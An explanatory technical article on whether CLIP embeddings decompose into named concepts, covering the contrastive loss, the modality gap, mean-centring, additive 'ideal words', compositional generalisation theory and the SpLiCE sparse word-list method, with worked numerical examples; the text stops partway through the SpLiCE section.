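# Whether CLIP embeddings can be read as concepts, and what that means for transparency

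## How CLIP makes embeddings, and what reading them as concepts would require

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. Each list is called an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole image or text. In one much-studied version, it is 512 numbers long. Other groups have built models with the same design, such as Google's SigLIP, and "CLIP-style model" covers them all.

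Many systems receive only the embedding, not the image. Anyone who wants to know why such a system rejected a photograph has to work it out from 512 unlabelled numbers. The optimistic view is that the vector is a mixture of concepts people can name, such as "dog" and "outdoors", and that the amount of each can be recovered. The more pessimistic view is that the concepts are too thoroughly mixed for any such breakdown to be more than a plausible story. There is evidence for both views, and much of the disagreement comes from people using "structured" and "entangled" to mean different things.

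### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and used them to train two networks from scratch, an image encoder and a text encoder, on the single task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. A last linear step maps each encoder's output into a shared space, and CLIP then rescales every vector to length one. The cosine of the angle between two such vectors (their cosine similarity) equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

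Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $t_i$ for the embedding of its caption and $N$ for the number of pairs in the batch. The loss for finding the caption from the image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{T\to I}$, swaps the roles of image and text, and training minimises the average of the two. Slight differences in similarity count more when the temperature, $\tau$, is smaller. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, and it fell from 0.07 to 0.01.

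Take a batch of three pairs with these invented similarities:

| | "a black dog on grass" | "a red bicycle by a wall" | "a brown dog on sand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the black dog | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| photo of the brown dog | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

At a temperature of 0.01, CLIP matches the black dog's photo to its own caption with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}+e^{-16})$, about 0.88, which gives a loss of $-\log 0.88$, or 0.13. The bicycle's loss is practically zero because its own caption scores 0.16 higher than the nearest wrong one. The average loss over all rows and columns is about 0.08, and essentially all of it comes from the two dogs. The next training step will therefore push the dogs apart using anything that differs between the two photographs, such as coat colour or grass against sand. Real batches hold 32,768 pairs, which makes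 the matching much harder, but training pushes similar pairs apart in the same way. Nothing in the formula refers to "black" or to "dog", so any tidy directions CLIP has for such concepts are a by-product of the matching.

### Classification and other uses

Zero-shot classification uses the same task CLIP was trained on, matching images with captions. To sort photographs into classes, CLIP embeds a caption for each class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), takes the dot product of each text vector $t_c$ with the image vector $x$, and picks the class with the largest result. Radford and colleagues point out that the text vectors therefore act as the weights of a linear classifier with no bias term. Their best model labelled 76.2 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs correctly without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

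Two side results in the CLIP paper matter for reading embeddings by comparing them with words. Putting the class name into "A photo of a …" rather than using it alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 such templates added another 3.5. CLIP therefore has many vectors for "dog", which vary with the phrasing. On most datasets, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to labelled embeddings) also beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25 points, so the image embeddings contained information that comparing them with the class-name vectors didn't recover.

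Search works the same way as classification. The system embeds the query, then ranks the stored image vectors by their dot product with it. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, list image generation, captioning, object detection and image editing among CLIP's other uses. Some image generators start directly from CLIP's embedding. The encoders are also still used as components of larger models. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, describe CLIP as a widely used visual backbone for vision–language models, in which a language model answers questions about pictures. These models commonly take a grid of vectors from inside the image encoder, one per patch of the picture, so findings about the single final embedding apply to them only indirectly. Those findings apply fully to search and to classifiers built on the frozen embedding.

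### The modality gap

Training makes a photograph more similar to its own caption than to other captions. It does not put the two in the same place. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found CLIP's image vectors in one region of the space and its text vectors in another, with nothing in between. This is the modality gap ("modality" meaning the kind of input). They measured it as the distance between the two averages,

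$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i \right\rVert = 0.82$$

on a sphere whose full diameter is 2. Others take the angle between the two averages, or train a linear classifier to tell image vectors from text vectors and report its accuracy. By that last yardstick the separation is total: Levi and Gilboa reached 100 per cent on MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, with just two of the 512 coordinates.

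Liang and colleagues proposed two causes for the gap. First, an untrained network's outputs already lie in a narrow cone (pairs of images put through a random ResNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.99), and two networks with different random weights have different cones, so the gap exists before training begins. Second, the loss preserves the gap during training. The loss rose when they moved the two sets of CLIP vectors towards each other. When they began training with the gap almost removed, at 0.04, it grew back to 0.75.

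Later work has put more of the blame on the loss. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the other proposed causes, still found a gap, and suggested calling it a "contrastive gap". The cleanest experiment is by Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They trained two encoders with the same design and the same starting weights, and fed both of them handwritten digits, with no text anywhere. At a temperature of 0.01 the two averages ended up 0.75 apart and a linear classifier could always tell which encoder a vector came from. At temperatures of 0.09 and above the distance fell to about 0.07 and the classifier was soon guessing. Their explanation is that some pairs always stay wrongly ranked, and at low temperature each of these costs roughly

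$$\frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. Squeezing all the similarities towards a common value cuts that cost without fixing a single ranking, and geometrically it means packing the captions into a tight cluster some way off from the image.

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the gap closes when the loss reaches its minimum, with or without cones, and that a gap remains only where the image vectors and the text vectors have collapsed into different flat subspaces. Mager and colleagues also accept that a perfect pair of encoders would have no gap, so the two papers disagree over which imperfection causes it. Levi and Gilboa suggest why an off-centre arrangement might help. Each modality fills a thin ellipsoidal shell away from the origin, and images or captions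 that resemble many others lie close to the average direction, which reduces the penalty for answers that are counted as wrong but are nearly right. The cause of the gap is not settled, but the digits experiment shows that it does not require differences between pictures and words.

Shrinking the gap does not necessarily improve CLIP. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned it at a high temperature, which cut the gap from 0.88 to 0.02 but also cut ImageNet accuracy from 51.9 to 15.5 per cent. Adding a few image–image and text–text pairs to the negative examples instead cut the gap to 0.12 and raised accuracy to 54.0 per cent.

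### Subtracting the mean

How well an embedding can be read as concepts depends on how much of the vector the offset takes up. Levi and Gilboa compared the length of each modality's average vector with the overall spread around it, using embeddings not yet rescaled to length one, and got ratios of 0.94 for images and 1.03 for text. Squaring these ratios shows that about half of the squared length of a typical image embedding is the same for every image, and so carries no information about whether a particular image shows a dog.

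The standard remedy is mean-centring: subtract the average image vector $m_I$ from every image and the average text vector $m_T$ from every text.

$$\tilde{x} = x - m_I, \qquad \tilde{t} = t - m_T$$

Both clouds now have an average of zero, and an image usually lies nearer to its caption than before. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) builds on this step and also matches the spread of each coordinate. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in averages explains most of the mismatch between the clouds, and that the rest, which centring does not remove, lies in directions that only images or only texts use.

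Centring also changes classifications. Multiply out the new dot product for class $c$:

$$\tilde{x}\cdot\tilde{t}_c = x\cdot t_c - m_I\cdot t_c - x\cdot m_T + m_I\cdot m_T$$

For a given image, only the first two terms vary with the class, so before any new rescaling, centring adds a fixed bonus or penalty of $-m_I\cdot t_c$ to each class's score, whatever the picture shows. Sato and colleagues derived the matching term for a related correction that shifts the image and text embeddings together. In their worst setting, an average of 67 per cent of the answers that the correction turned from right to wrong went to five classes per dataset. Centring itself changed accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. It is a sensible step before reading a vector, but a downstream zero-shot classifier still uses the uncentred vector.

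### Directions as concepts

Most methods for reading embeddings rely on the linear representation hypothesis, an idea from research on language models that a concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, illustrate it with pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept, such as a clean carpet and the same carpet dirty. The hypothesis holds for that concept if the embeddings in each pair differ by a multiple of one fixed vector, $f(\text{dirty}) - f(\text{clean}) = \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ may change from pair to pair. A stronger property, additivity, requires the same difference every time. A sparse version of the hypothesis says that the space holds many more concept directions than it has dimensions, and that any one embedding uses only a few of them. The hypothesis holds partly for images.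 Across 46 image encoders, Sonthalia and colleagues found a consistent direction for going from two to three within every kind of picture they tried (handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots, spheres). A direction estimated on one kind of picture carried over detectably to another kind in only 47 per cent of cases, though CLIP-style models did better than most.

### Five things "structured" can mean

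Someone who calls the embeddings structured may be making any of these claims:

1. The embeddings prefer some directions. The cloud of vectors is stretched or bunched along certain lines instead of looking the same from every side. The ellipsoids of Levi and Gilboa already satisfy this, and nobody needs to know what the directions mean.
2. A linear probe can read a concept. There are weights $w$ and a threshold $b$ such that $w\cdot x > b$ for photographs with a dog and not for the rest.
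3. Concept vectors add. The embedding of "a red car" is close to a vector for "red" plus a vector for "car".
4. A short list of named concepts rebuilds the vector: $x \approx c_1 d_1 + \dots + c_k d_k$, with few terms and a name for each $d$. Sparse word lists are the best-known attempt.
5. The named concepts are what a later decision depends on. Take away the "dog" and the decision changes in the way the explanation predicts.

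Only the last claim is about a decision. The other four describe the vector, and they can all be true while the last is false. Suppose an embedding space has three perpendicular directions, for "dog", for "grass" and for the logo an animal shelter prints on its photographs. An image gets 0.7 along "dog" if it shows a dog, 0.7 along "grass" if it shows grass, and 0.14 along "logo" if it shows the logo. All four descriptive claims hold in this example. The embeddings have three preferred directions, a probe can detect each concept without error, and the vectors add exactly. For a dog on a lawn with the logo in the corner, "dog" and "grass" alone account for 98 per cent of the vector's squared length.

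Someone then trains a classifier on these embeddings to predict which animals will find a home. The shelter with the logo is good at finding homes for its animals, so the classifier puts all its weight on the logo. "Dog, grass" still describes the vector well, but the decision would stay the same if both the dog and the grass disappeared.

Adding "logo" to the list helps, but the list then records how much of each concept is present and leaves out what the classifier does with it. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ the two fit together exactly,

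$$w\cdot x = \sum_k c_k\,(w\cdot d_k) + w\cdot r$$

where $r$ is whatever the list failed to rebuild. Reconstruction scores measure how long $r$ is. The decision depends on $w\cdot r$, which can be large when $r$ is short. With a neural network in place of the linear classifier no such neat split exists, and the way to find out is to change a concept and run the system again.

Something similar happens in real models. When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the directions that only one modality uses, some of which are among the most active in the dictionary, the modality gap collapsed and performance did not drop. Some of the removed directions had contributed a lot to reconstructing the embeddings but almost nothing to matching images with captions.

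### What "entangled" can mean

In the mildest case, the vectors for two concepts overlap. Say the vectors for "snow" and "skis" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A photograph of skis in a shop window then scores 0.6 for snow. Anyone who knows both vectors can correct for the overlap by solving two equations in two unknowns. With thousands of concepts in 512 dimensions, the equations no longer have a unique solution, so anyone interpreting the embedding has to assume that only a few concepts are present at once.

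Concepts can also appear together in the data. If nearly every photograph of a beach includes the sea, a probe trained to detect beaches may respond to the sea, even if the directions for the two concepts are perpendicular. It will help to add photographs of beaches with the sea out of frame, rather than more photographs of the same sort.

The direction for a concept may depend on the kind of image used to estimate it. Sonthalia and colleagues estimated a direction for the change from two to three using pictures of raised fingers. In the CLIP model for which they report figures, that direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 with the same change in other pictures of fingers but 0.23 with the change in handwritten digits, so it would work poorly for editing digits.

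Some class names have two meanings. ImageNet has one class for the crane that is a bird and another for the construction machine, and Radford and colleagues noted that the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word alone.

Even if every concept can be read from an embedding, the information about which concepts belong together may be lost. If the embedding of "a red cube and a blue sphere" is exactly the sum of vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere", then "a blue cube and a red sphere" has the same embedding. This is a failure of binding, caused here by the same additivity that makes the vector easy to read.

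## Evidence that concept vectors add up

If concept vectors add, changing "a red car" to "a blue car" shifts the embedding by the same vector as changing "a red house" to "a blue house". Testing this requires only a list of captions and some averaging. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP's text encoder this way and found that the sums hold approximately. Later researchers tested photographs, where the evidence is more mixed, and studied why an encoder would add concepts. The sums are accurate enough to replace thousands of captions in a classifier, but they leave a large part of the embeddings unexplained.

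### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues consider a set of captions that combine every attribute on one list with every object on another. They call the set decomposable if each attribute and each object can be assigned one vector so that $t_{(a,o)}$, the embedding of the caption with attribute $a$ and object $o$, is always the sum of the vectors for $a$ and $o$. The definition extends to three or more factors in the same way. The condition is demanding because, with ten colours and ten objects, the 100 caption embeddings span at most 19 dimensions if they decompose exactly, and vectors picked at random would not do that.

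The attribute and object vectors are not unique, because adding something to every attribute and subtracting it from every object leaves all the sums unchanged. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by taking out the mean:

$$t_{(a,o)} = m + d_a + d_o, \qquad \sum_a d_a = 0, \quad \sum_o d_o = 0$$

They call the centred vectors $d_a$ and $d_o$ "ideal words". Real embeddings fit the equation only roughly, but the closest fit (in squared distance) is easy to find. In that fit, $m$ is the average of all the caption embeddings, and the ideal word for "red" is the average embedding of the captions containing "red", minus $m$.

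Here is an invented example in two dimensions:

| Caption | Embedding | Rebuilt from ideal words |
|---|---|---|
| red car | (2, 2) | (1.9, 2) |
| red house | (2, 0) | (2.1, 0) |
| blue car | (0, 2) | (0.1, 2) |
| blue house | (0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0) |

The mean is (1.1, 1.0). The two "red" captions average (2, 1), and subtracting the mean gives the ideal word for "red", (0.9, 0). The same step gives (−0.9, 0) for "blue", (−0.1, 1) for "car" and (0.1, −1) for "house". Adding the mean, "blue" and "house" gives (0.3, 0), which is 0.1 away from the actual vector for "blue house".

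The other three captions are also off by 0.1, even though only the blue house is out of place. If it had been at (0, 0), all four would have fitted perfectly. Averaging has spread one caption's error over the whole grid. This matters less on bigger grids. With ten colours and ten objects, 81 per cent of the error would stay with the odd caption.

The ideal word for "red" is also the exact opposite of the one for "blue" here, because the list has only two colours. Adding "green" to the list changes the ideal word for "red". An ideal word describes a value relative to the listed alternatives, so it is not a fixed direction for that value that someone could look up in any embedding.

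### When the sum is exact

CLIP's training treats the dot product of a caption and an image as a log-probability, up to a constant and the temperature, which only rescales it. For an image with embedding $x$, a decomposable set of captions therefore gives

$$p(a,o \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp(t_{(a,o)}\cdot x) = \exp(m\cdot x)\,\exp(d_a\cdot x)\,\exp(d_o\cdot x)$$

The first term is the same for every caption, the second depends only on the attribute, and the third depends only on the object. When a probability splits up this way, the attribute and the object are independent given the image. Trager and colleagues prove that the converse also holds if the image vectors span the whole space. In that case, caption embeddings decompose exactly if and only if the model's probabilities make the factors conditionally independent given any image.

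In other words, the object named in the caption must not change the model's odds between the colours. The invented example slightly violates this condition. For an image at (1, 0), the odds of "red" against "blue" are $e^{2}$, or 7.4 to 1, if the caption is about a car, and $e^{1.6}$, or 5.0 to 1, if it is about a house.

The phrase "green house" fits a sum of concept vectors badly. Given a photograph of a glass greenhouse full of tomatoes, "green" is a good choice of word if the next word is "house" and a poor one if the next word is "car". The odds of "green" against "red" therefore depend on the object, and no sum can reproduce that. Trager and colleagues tested the phrase on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes its input from a CLIP-style text encoder. With the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected what "green" meant in the pictures. They then replaced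 the prompt's encoding with a sum of "ideal words", vectors averaged over five colours and four objects, and got houses that were green in colour. When they computed "green" from the "house" captions alone, increasing its weight made the pictures look more like greenhouses. These experiments used the text encoder's output before its last projection, so they are only indirect evidence about the final embedding. Sets of captions containing idioms, such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", also fitted a sum measurably worse than sets of ordinary phrases.

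Trager and colleagues show that if the best colour for an image is the same whichever object the caption names, ideal words will pick that colour too, however far their sums are from the original embeddings. Ideal words can therefore be useful for classification even when they approximate the embeddings poorly, so a good classification score is weak evidence that the embeddings decompose well.

### Classifying with ideal words

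Trager and colleagues tried ideal words on two collections of photographs labeled with an attribute and an object. MIT-States has 115 attributes and 245 objects, so the usual zero-shot classifier compares each photograph with 28,175 captions. Ideal words cut that to 360 vectors. UT Zappos has 16 attributes and 12 types of shoe, which makes 192 captions. The table below also includes a comparison method, "real words", which embeds the attribute and the object in separate captions, such as "image of a sliced object" and "image of a banana".

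| Dataset | Text vectors | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| | real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| | ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | full captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| | real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| | ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

These accuracies are all low, but they are far above guessing, which would find the right pair 0.004 per cent of the time on MIT-States and 0.5 per cent on UT Zappos. They are high enough to compare full captions with sums. Replacing the captions with sums lowers accuracy only slightly on one dataset and raises it on the other, so the sums keep most of the information CLIP was using to tell these labels apart. But the accuracies are too low to justify reading attributes off photographs, because even with ideal words the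 attribute is wrong nearly four times in five on MIT-States.

The gain on MIT-States is also weaker evidence for additivity than it looks. Sums that matched the caption embeddings perfectly would have scored the same 7.7 per cent. The actual sums did better because they left something out, likely the quirks of individual captions, which lower the score when there are 28,175 captions to choose from and only a small portion describe any photograph in the test set.

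Ideal words can also make a classifier less dependent on irrelevant features. The Waterbirds dataset has photographs of land birds and water birds, some of them against a background that doesn't match the bird. CLIP's zero-shot classifier was 84.4 per cent accurate overall but only 45.3 per cent accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Trager and colleagues wrote captions for each kind of bird on various backgrounds and averaged the caption embeddings over the backgrounds, which raised accuracy to 64.6 per cent on the worst group and 88.0 per cent overall. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the irrelevant feature is gender, the same averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8 to 83.9 per cent but lowered overall accuracy by about two points.

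A gap of 23 points remained on Waterbirds. Perfect additivity would not have closed it, because averaging changes only the captions, and the photograph's embedding still contains the water. If the vector from "land bird" to "water bird" points even partly in the same direction as the one from land to water, the background still affects the score. For the background to have no effect, the concept vectors must be perpendicular to each other as well as additive.

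### How much comes from shared wording

"A photo of a red car" and "a photo of a red house" share most of their words, so even an untrained text encoder may well give them similar embeddings. Trager and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements on an encoder with random weights.

On MIT-States, the average squared distance between a caption's embedding and its rebuilt version was 0.23 with the trained encoder and 0.04 with the random one. These distances aren't directly comparable, because the random encoder places all the captions closer together. The average squared distance between two captions was 0.10 with the random encoder and 0.78 with the trained one. Divided by these averages, the rebuilding error was 29 per cent for the trained encoder and about 40 per cent for the random one. On UT Zappos, it was 28 per cent and about 70 per cent. Training therefore improves the fit, but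 some of the additivity is present before training.

The evidence is more convincing when the texts being compared share no words. With the trained encoder, "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" form a roughly regular prism, in which the step from male to female is about the same each time. This pattern disappears with an untrained encoder, as does the one for countries and their capitals. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) similarly reports that additive structure is present before training when the factors match the words in the string, but emerges during training when they depend on meaning. Tests of additivity on templated captions therefore need an untrained encoder for comparison.

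### Adding up photographs

All the sums so far were of text embeddings. Explaining a decision about a photograph requires its image embedding to be a sum of concept vectors too.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) introduces a way to describe embeddings with short lists of words. It also includes a quick check of whether the embedding of two combined inputs is close to a weighted sum of their separate embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right quarter, embedded the result, and found the two weights that best rebuilt this embedding from those of the separate pictures. On ImageNet, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the rebuilt embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real one. Two other image datasets gave nearly the same figures.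 Joining two captions end to end gave weights of 0.59 and 0.47 and a cosine similarity of 0.88. Bhalla and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that CLIP embeddings are linear.

For images it is weak evidence. A cosine of 0.76 leaves 42 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and some of the other 58 per cent comes free. If the average image vector makes up about half of the squared length here too, as Levi and Gilboa found, two photographs with no connection to the composite would still get weights of about 0.33 each and a cosine of about 0.58. The evidence for additivity is the rise from 0.58 to 0.76, and subtracting the mean first would have made it easier to see. (In fairness, half the canvas is blank, which probably lowers the cosine.)

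The larger problem is that the two pictures occupy separate parts of the canvas, so an encoder could pass this test by summarising each part and averaging the summaries. In a photograph of a red car, "red" and "car" describe the same part of the image. The test doesn't show whether they have separate vectors, or whether the embedding records which attribute belongs to which object when there are several.

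Trager and colleagues ran a more informative retrieval experiment. The task was to find photographs of a particular garment, given five example photographs of it and a query such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch". They embedded the query with the plain word "shirt", subtracted the average embedding of shirt photographs and added the average of the five examples. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right photograph always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. This arithmetic scored 37.0, against 28.4 for a method that trains a new word for each garment and 17.6 for the text alone. Without the subtraction, it scored only 22.1. Subtracting one image average from another cancels the modality gap and leaves whatever makes this shirt different from other shirts, which can apparently be added to a caption. The test set had only 221 photographs,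 all of clothes.

*Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina et al., 2025) decomposes image embeddings directly. This is harder than decomposing captions, because a photograph of a rusty bucket also shows a yard and some weather, and many combinations have no photographs at all. CLIP's embeddings also lie on a sphere, and adding two of them generally gives a point off the sphere. Berasi and colleagues therefore find the embeddings' average point on the sphere, project every embedding onto the flat space that touches the sphere there, and average the projections of all the photographs that share an attribute or an object. Photographs that CLIP matches well to their caption get more weight. To build a combination, they add the attribute's vector to the object's and project the sum back onto the sphere. This classified combinations better than the same method did without accounting for curvature.

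The supplement to *Not Only Text* reports mixed results for the image vectors against CLIP's ordinary zero-shot classifier. On UT Zappos, attribute accuracy rose from 24.1 to 36.3 per cent and object accuracy from 58.3 to 64.1. On MIT-States, attribute accuracy fell from 33.0 to 28.1 per cent and object accuracy from 52.1 to 45.3. The candidate labels were restricted, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table above. The comparison favours the image vectors, which come from tens of thousands of labelled photographs, while the zero-shot classifier uses none. The loss on MIT-States is therefore more informative than the gain on UT Zappos.

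Berasi and colleagues also generated images from some of their summed vectors. The "boat" vector produced water in the image even when they added it to "desert". "Tiger" plus "horse" gave something close to a zebra, and "dog" plus "forest" something close to a bear. Boats and water appear together in the data, as do beaches and the sea, so a vector can be mislabeled even if it adds well.

Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality with Primitives* that recognising new combinations does not require summed vectors. They scored each photograph against the attribute vector and the object vector separately and added the two scores, which was enough on the same kinds of benchmark. The method also worked with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images without text, so the structure does not come from language. But two unrelated detectors, one for "sliced" and one for "banana",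 would pass the same test. Success on these benchmarks therefore shows that a simple classifier can read the concepts, but not that the embedding of a sliced banana is the sum of two parts.

### Why new combinations would require sums

CLIP's training photographs show many cats sitting on people and very few people sitting on cats, yet "a photo of a person" should match both. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) examines what embeddings must look like for classifiers to handle every new combination of familiar concepts. It sets three requirements for a classifier that reads each concept from the embedding with linear weights. Divisibility means that every combination of concepts has a region of the embedding space that the classifier assigns to it. Transferability means that a classifier trained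 on any permitted subset of the combinations classifies all of them correctly. Stability, which is stricter, means that classifiers trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every image.

For concepts with two values each, and classifiers that learn by gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, they prove that these requirements force the embeddings to be exact sums of concept vectors. The change vectors for different concepts must also be perpendicular. The result holds for any training set of just over half of all combinations. It also holds for small sets made up of one starting combination and, for each concept, another that differs from it only in that concept.

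The proof uses a known fact about this kind of training: when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent finds the one farthest from the nearest examples. Stability means that the choice of training examples must not change the answers, which is only possible if every example lies exactly at the minimum distance from the boundary. The score for "red" is then the same for red cars and red houses. Changing the colour therefore always adds the same vector, and changing the object moves the embedding parallel to the colour boundary, at right angles to the colour change.

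The cars and houses from earlier show what goes wrong when the sums are not exact. A colour classifier trained on everything except the blue house has its boundary at 1.0 on the horizontal axis, halfway between 0 and 2. One trained on everything except the blue car has its boundary at 1.2, halfway between 0.4 and 2. Both classify all four captions correctly, but the first labels an embedding at (1.1, 1) red and the second labels it blue. Moving the blue house to (0, 0) makes the sums exact, and the two boundaries coincide.

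Even when concept vectors add exactly, a classifier can mislabel a combination it wasn't trained on, as in the Waterbirds problem, if the concept directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose the blue house is at (0, 0), the red house at (2, 0), the blue car at (1.2, 2) and the red car at (3.2, 2). These vectors add exactly, but going from house to car also moves the embedding towards red. A colour classifier trained without the blue car puts its boundary at 1.0 on the horizontal axis, so it labels the blue car, at 1.2, as red.

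Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers can handle every combination of $k$ concepts only if the embedding has at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. An embedding of 512 numbers can therefore support at most 512 freely combining concepts.

### How close real encoders come

CLIP does not handle every new combination correctly, so the theorem does not tell us that its embeddings are sums. Uselis and colleagues measured how close they come, along with those of SigLIP and DINO, on three datasets of controlled images. In one of them, dSprites, each image is a simple shape with a known size, colour, orientation and position. They estimated the concept vectors by averaging, as Trager and colleagues had done, and calculated the share of the variation that the sums explain:

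$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert x - m\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt embedding and $m$ the average one. A perfect sum scores 1, and the four invented captions score 0.995. Before calculating this they kept only the part of each embedding that linear probes for the listed concepts use, and rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the result.

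The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6. An untrained encoder scored between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset, and every trained model beat it on every dataset. Change vectors for different concepts were also closer to perpendicular in the trained models, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in the untrained one. The average similarity between change vectors for the same concept was about 0.54, so changing a single concept does not always shift the embedding in the same direction.

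They then trained probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on combinations the probes had not seen. Encoders with a higher $R^2$ had higher accuracy on all three datasets, and the pattern persisted when they varied the amount of training data. This result fits the theory, but it is a correlation across models, and better encoders may do better on both measures. The measures are also not fully independent, because the probes determine which part of the embedding is used to compute $R^2$.

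The theorem covers an idealised case. It assumes that each concept has two values, but several of the measured concepts have many. Stability requires identical probabilities after retraining. Uselis and colleagues call this an idealisation and leave a version that tolerates small differences to future work. They also keep the encoder fixed and retrain only the classifier, whereas CLIP's encoders were trained once, on one dataset. The theory assumes that each image has one value per concept, so it does not cover a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere.

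The most important finding for reading embeddings is that sums of concept vectors fit them only partly. On simple images with a known list of concepts, these sums explain about half of the variation in the part of the embedding that probes can read. An ordinary photograph has no such list, so anyone describing its embedding must first choose the concepts.

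## Describing an embedding with a short list of words

SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, describes CLIP's embedding of an image with a few weighted words and phrases. It chooses them from a list of 15,000 that are common in the captions of a large image collection, so that their weighted text embeddings add up to roughly the image's embedding. The method needs no labels and no training.

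Bhalla and colleagues show several descriptions of photographs from MS-COCO. Here are the four heaviest words for each of four pictures, in order of weight (the weights lie between 0.03 and 0.10):

| What the human caption mentions | Heaviest words |
|---|---|
| a cat looking at a bathtub | cat, shower, tabby cat, scratching |
| a horse and a foal on a beach | wild horses, blackandwhite bw, mare, beach sand |
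| a sad-faced orange with a knife stuck in it | vitamin c, oranges, fresh orange, depression |
| an adult walking with an orange umbrella | red umbrella, umbrella, woman walks, businessman |

Most of these words fit, and "blackandwhite bw" shows that the embedding also records the style of a photograph. But the knife isn't among the seven words shown for the third picture. The orange umbrella is listed as red (with "orange background" further down the list), and the person under it is listed as both a woman and a businessman. Someone who has only the list cannot tell whether such errors come from CLIP or from the search for words.

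### When a short list exists

Bhalla and colleagues give four conditions that together guarantee a short list:

1. Any one image or text involves only a few of all possible concepts.
2. The embedding depends on the concepts alone. Lighting, camera position and the choice between synonyms don't affect it.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so each one contributes its own vector, scaled by how strongly it is present.
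4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

In the proof, the second and third conditions make an image embedding a weighted sum of concept vectors, and the first makes most of the weights zero. The fourth lets text vectors stand in for image vectors. The proof in the appendix also needs a fifth condition, that each concept's vector is the embedding of the word for that concept.

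Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly. The modality gap violates the fourth condition, and the third holds only in part. Uselis and colleagues found that sums of concept vectors explained about half of the variation they measured, even in very simple images. Bhalla and colleagues' own check of the third condition was the test with two pictures on one canvas.

Even if all the conditions held, there could be a second short list that fits equally well. A textbook result on sparse recovery (rebuilding a vector from a few pieces) guarantees that an exact list of $k$ words has no equally short rival if

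$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest cosine similarity between any two vectors in the dictionary. For lists of two words, every pair in the vocabulary would need a similarity below one third. "Umbrella" and "red umbrella" are almost certainly closer than that. The guarantee covers the worst case, and many lists will be unique without it, but a vocabulary full of related words leaves plenty of room for rivals.

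### From the embedding to the list

The vocabulary comes from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions. Bhalla and colleagues counted the words and two-word phrases in the captions and filtered out sexually explicit material. They pruned the list until no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped phrases whose embedding was that close to the average of their two words' embeddings. They kept the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common phrases. This list doesn't depend on anyone's guess about which concepts will matter for a task.

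SpLiCE then mean-centres the vectors, subtracting one average from the image vectors and another from the vocabulary vectors, and rescales each vector to length one. To see what centring removes, Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE on the average image vector. The resulting words included "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which suggests that the average mostly encodes "this is a photograph".

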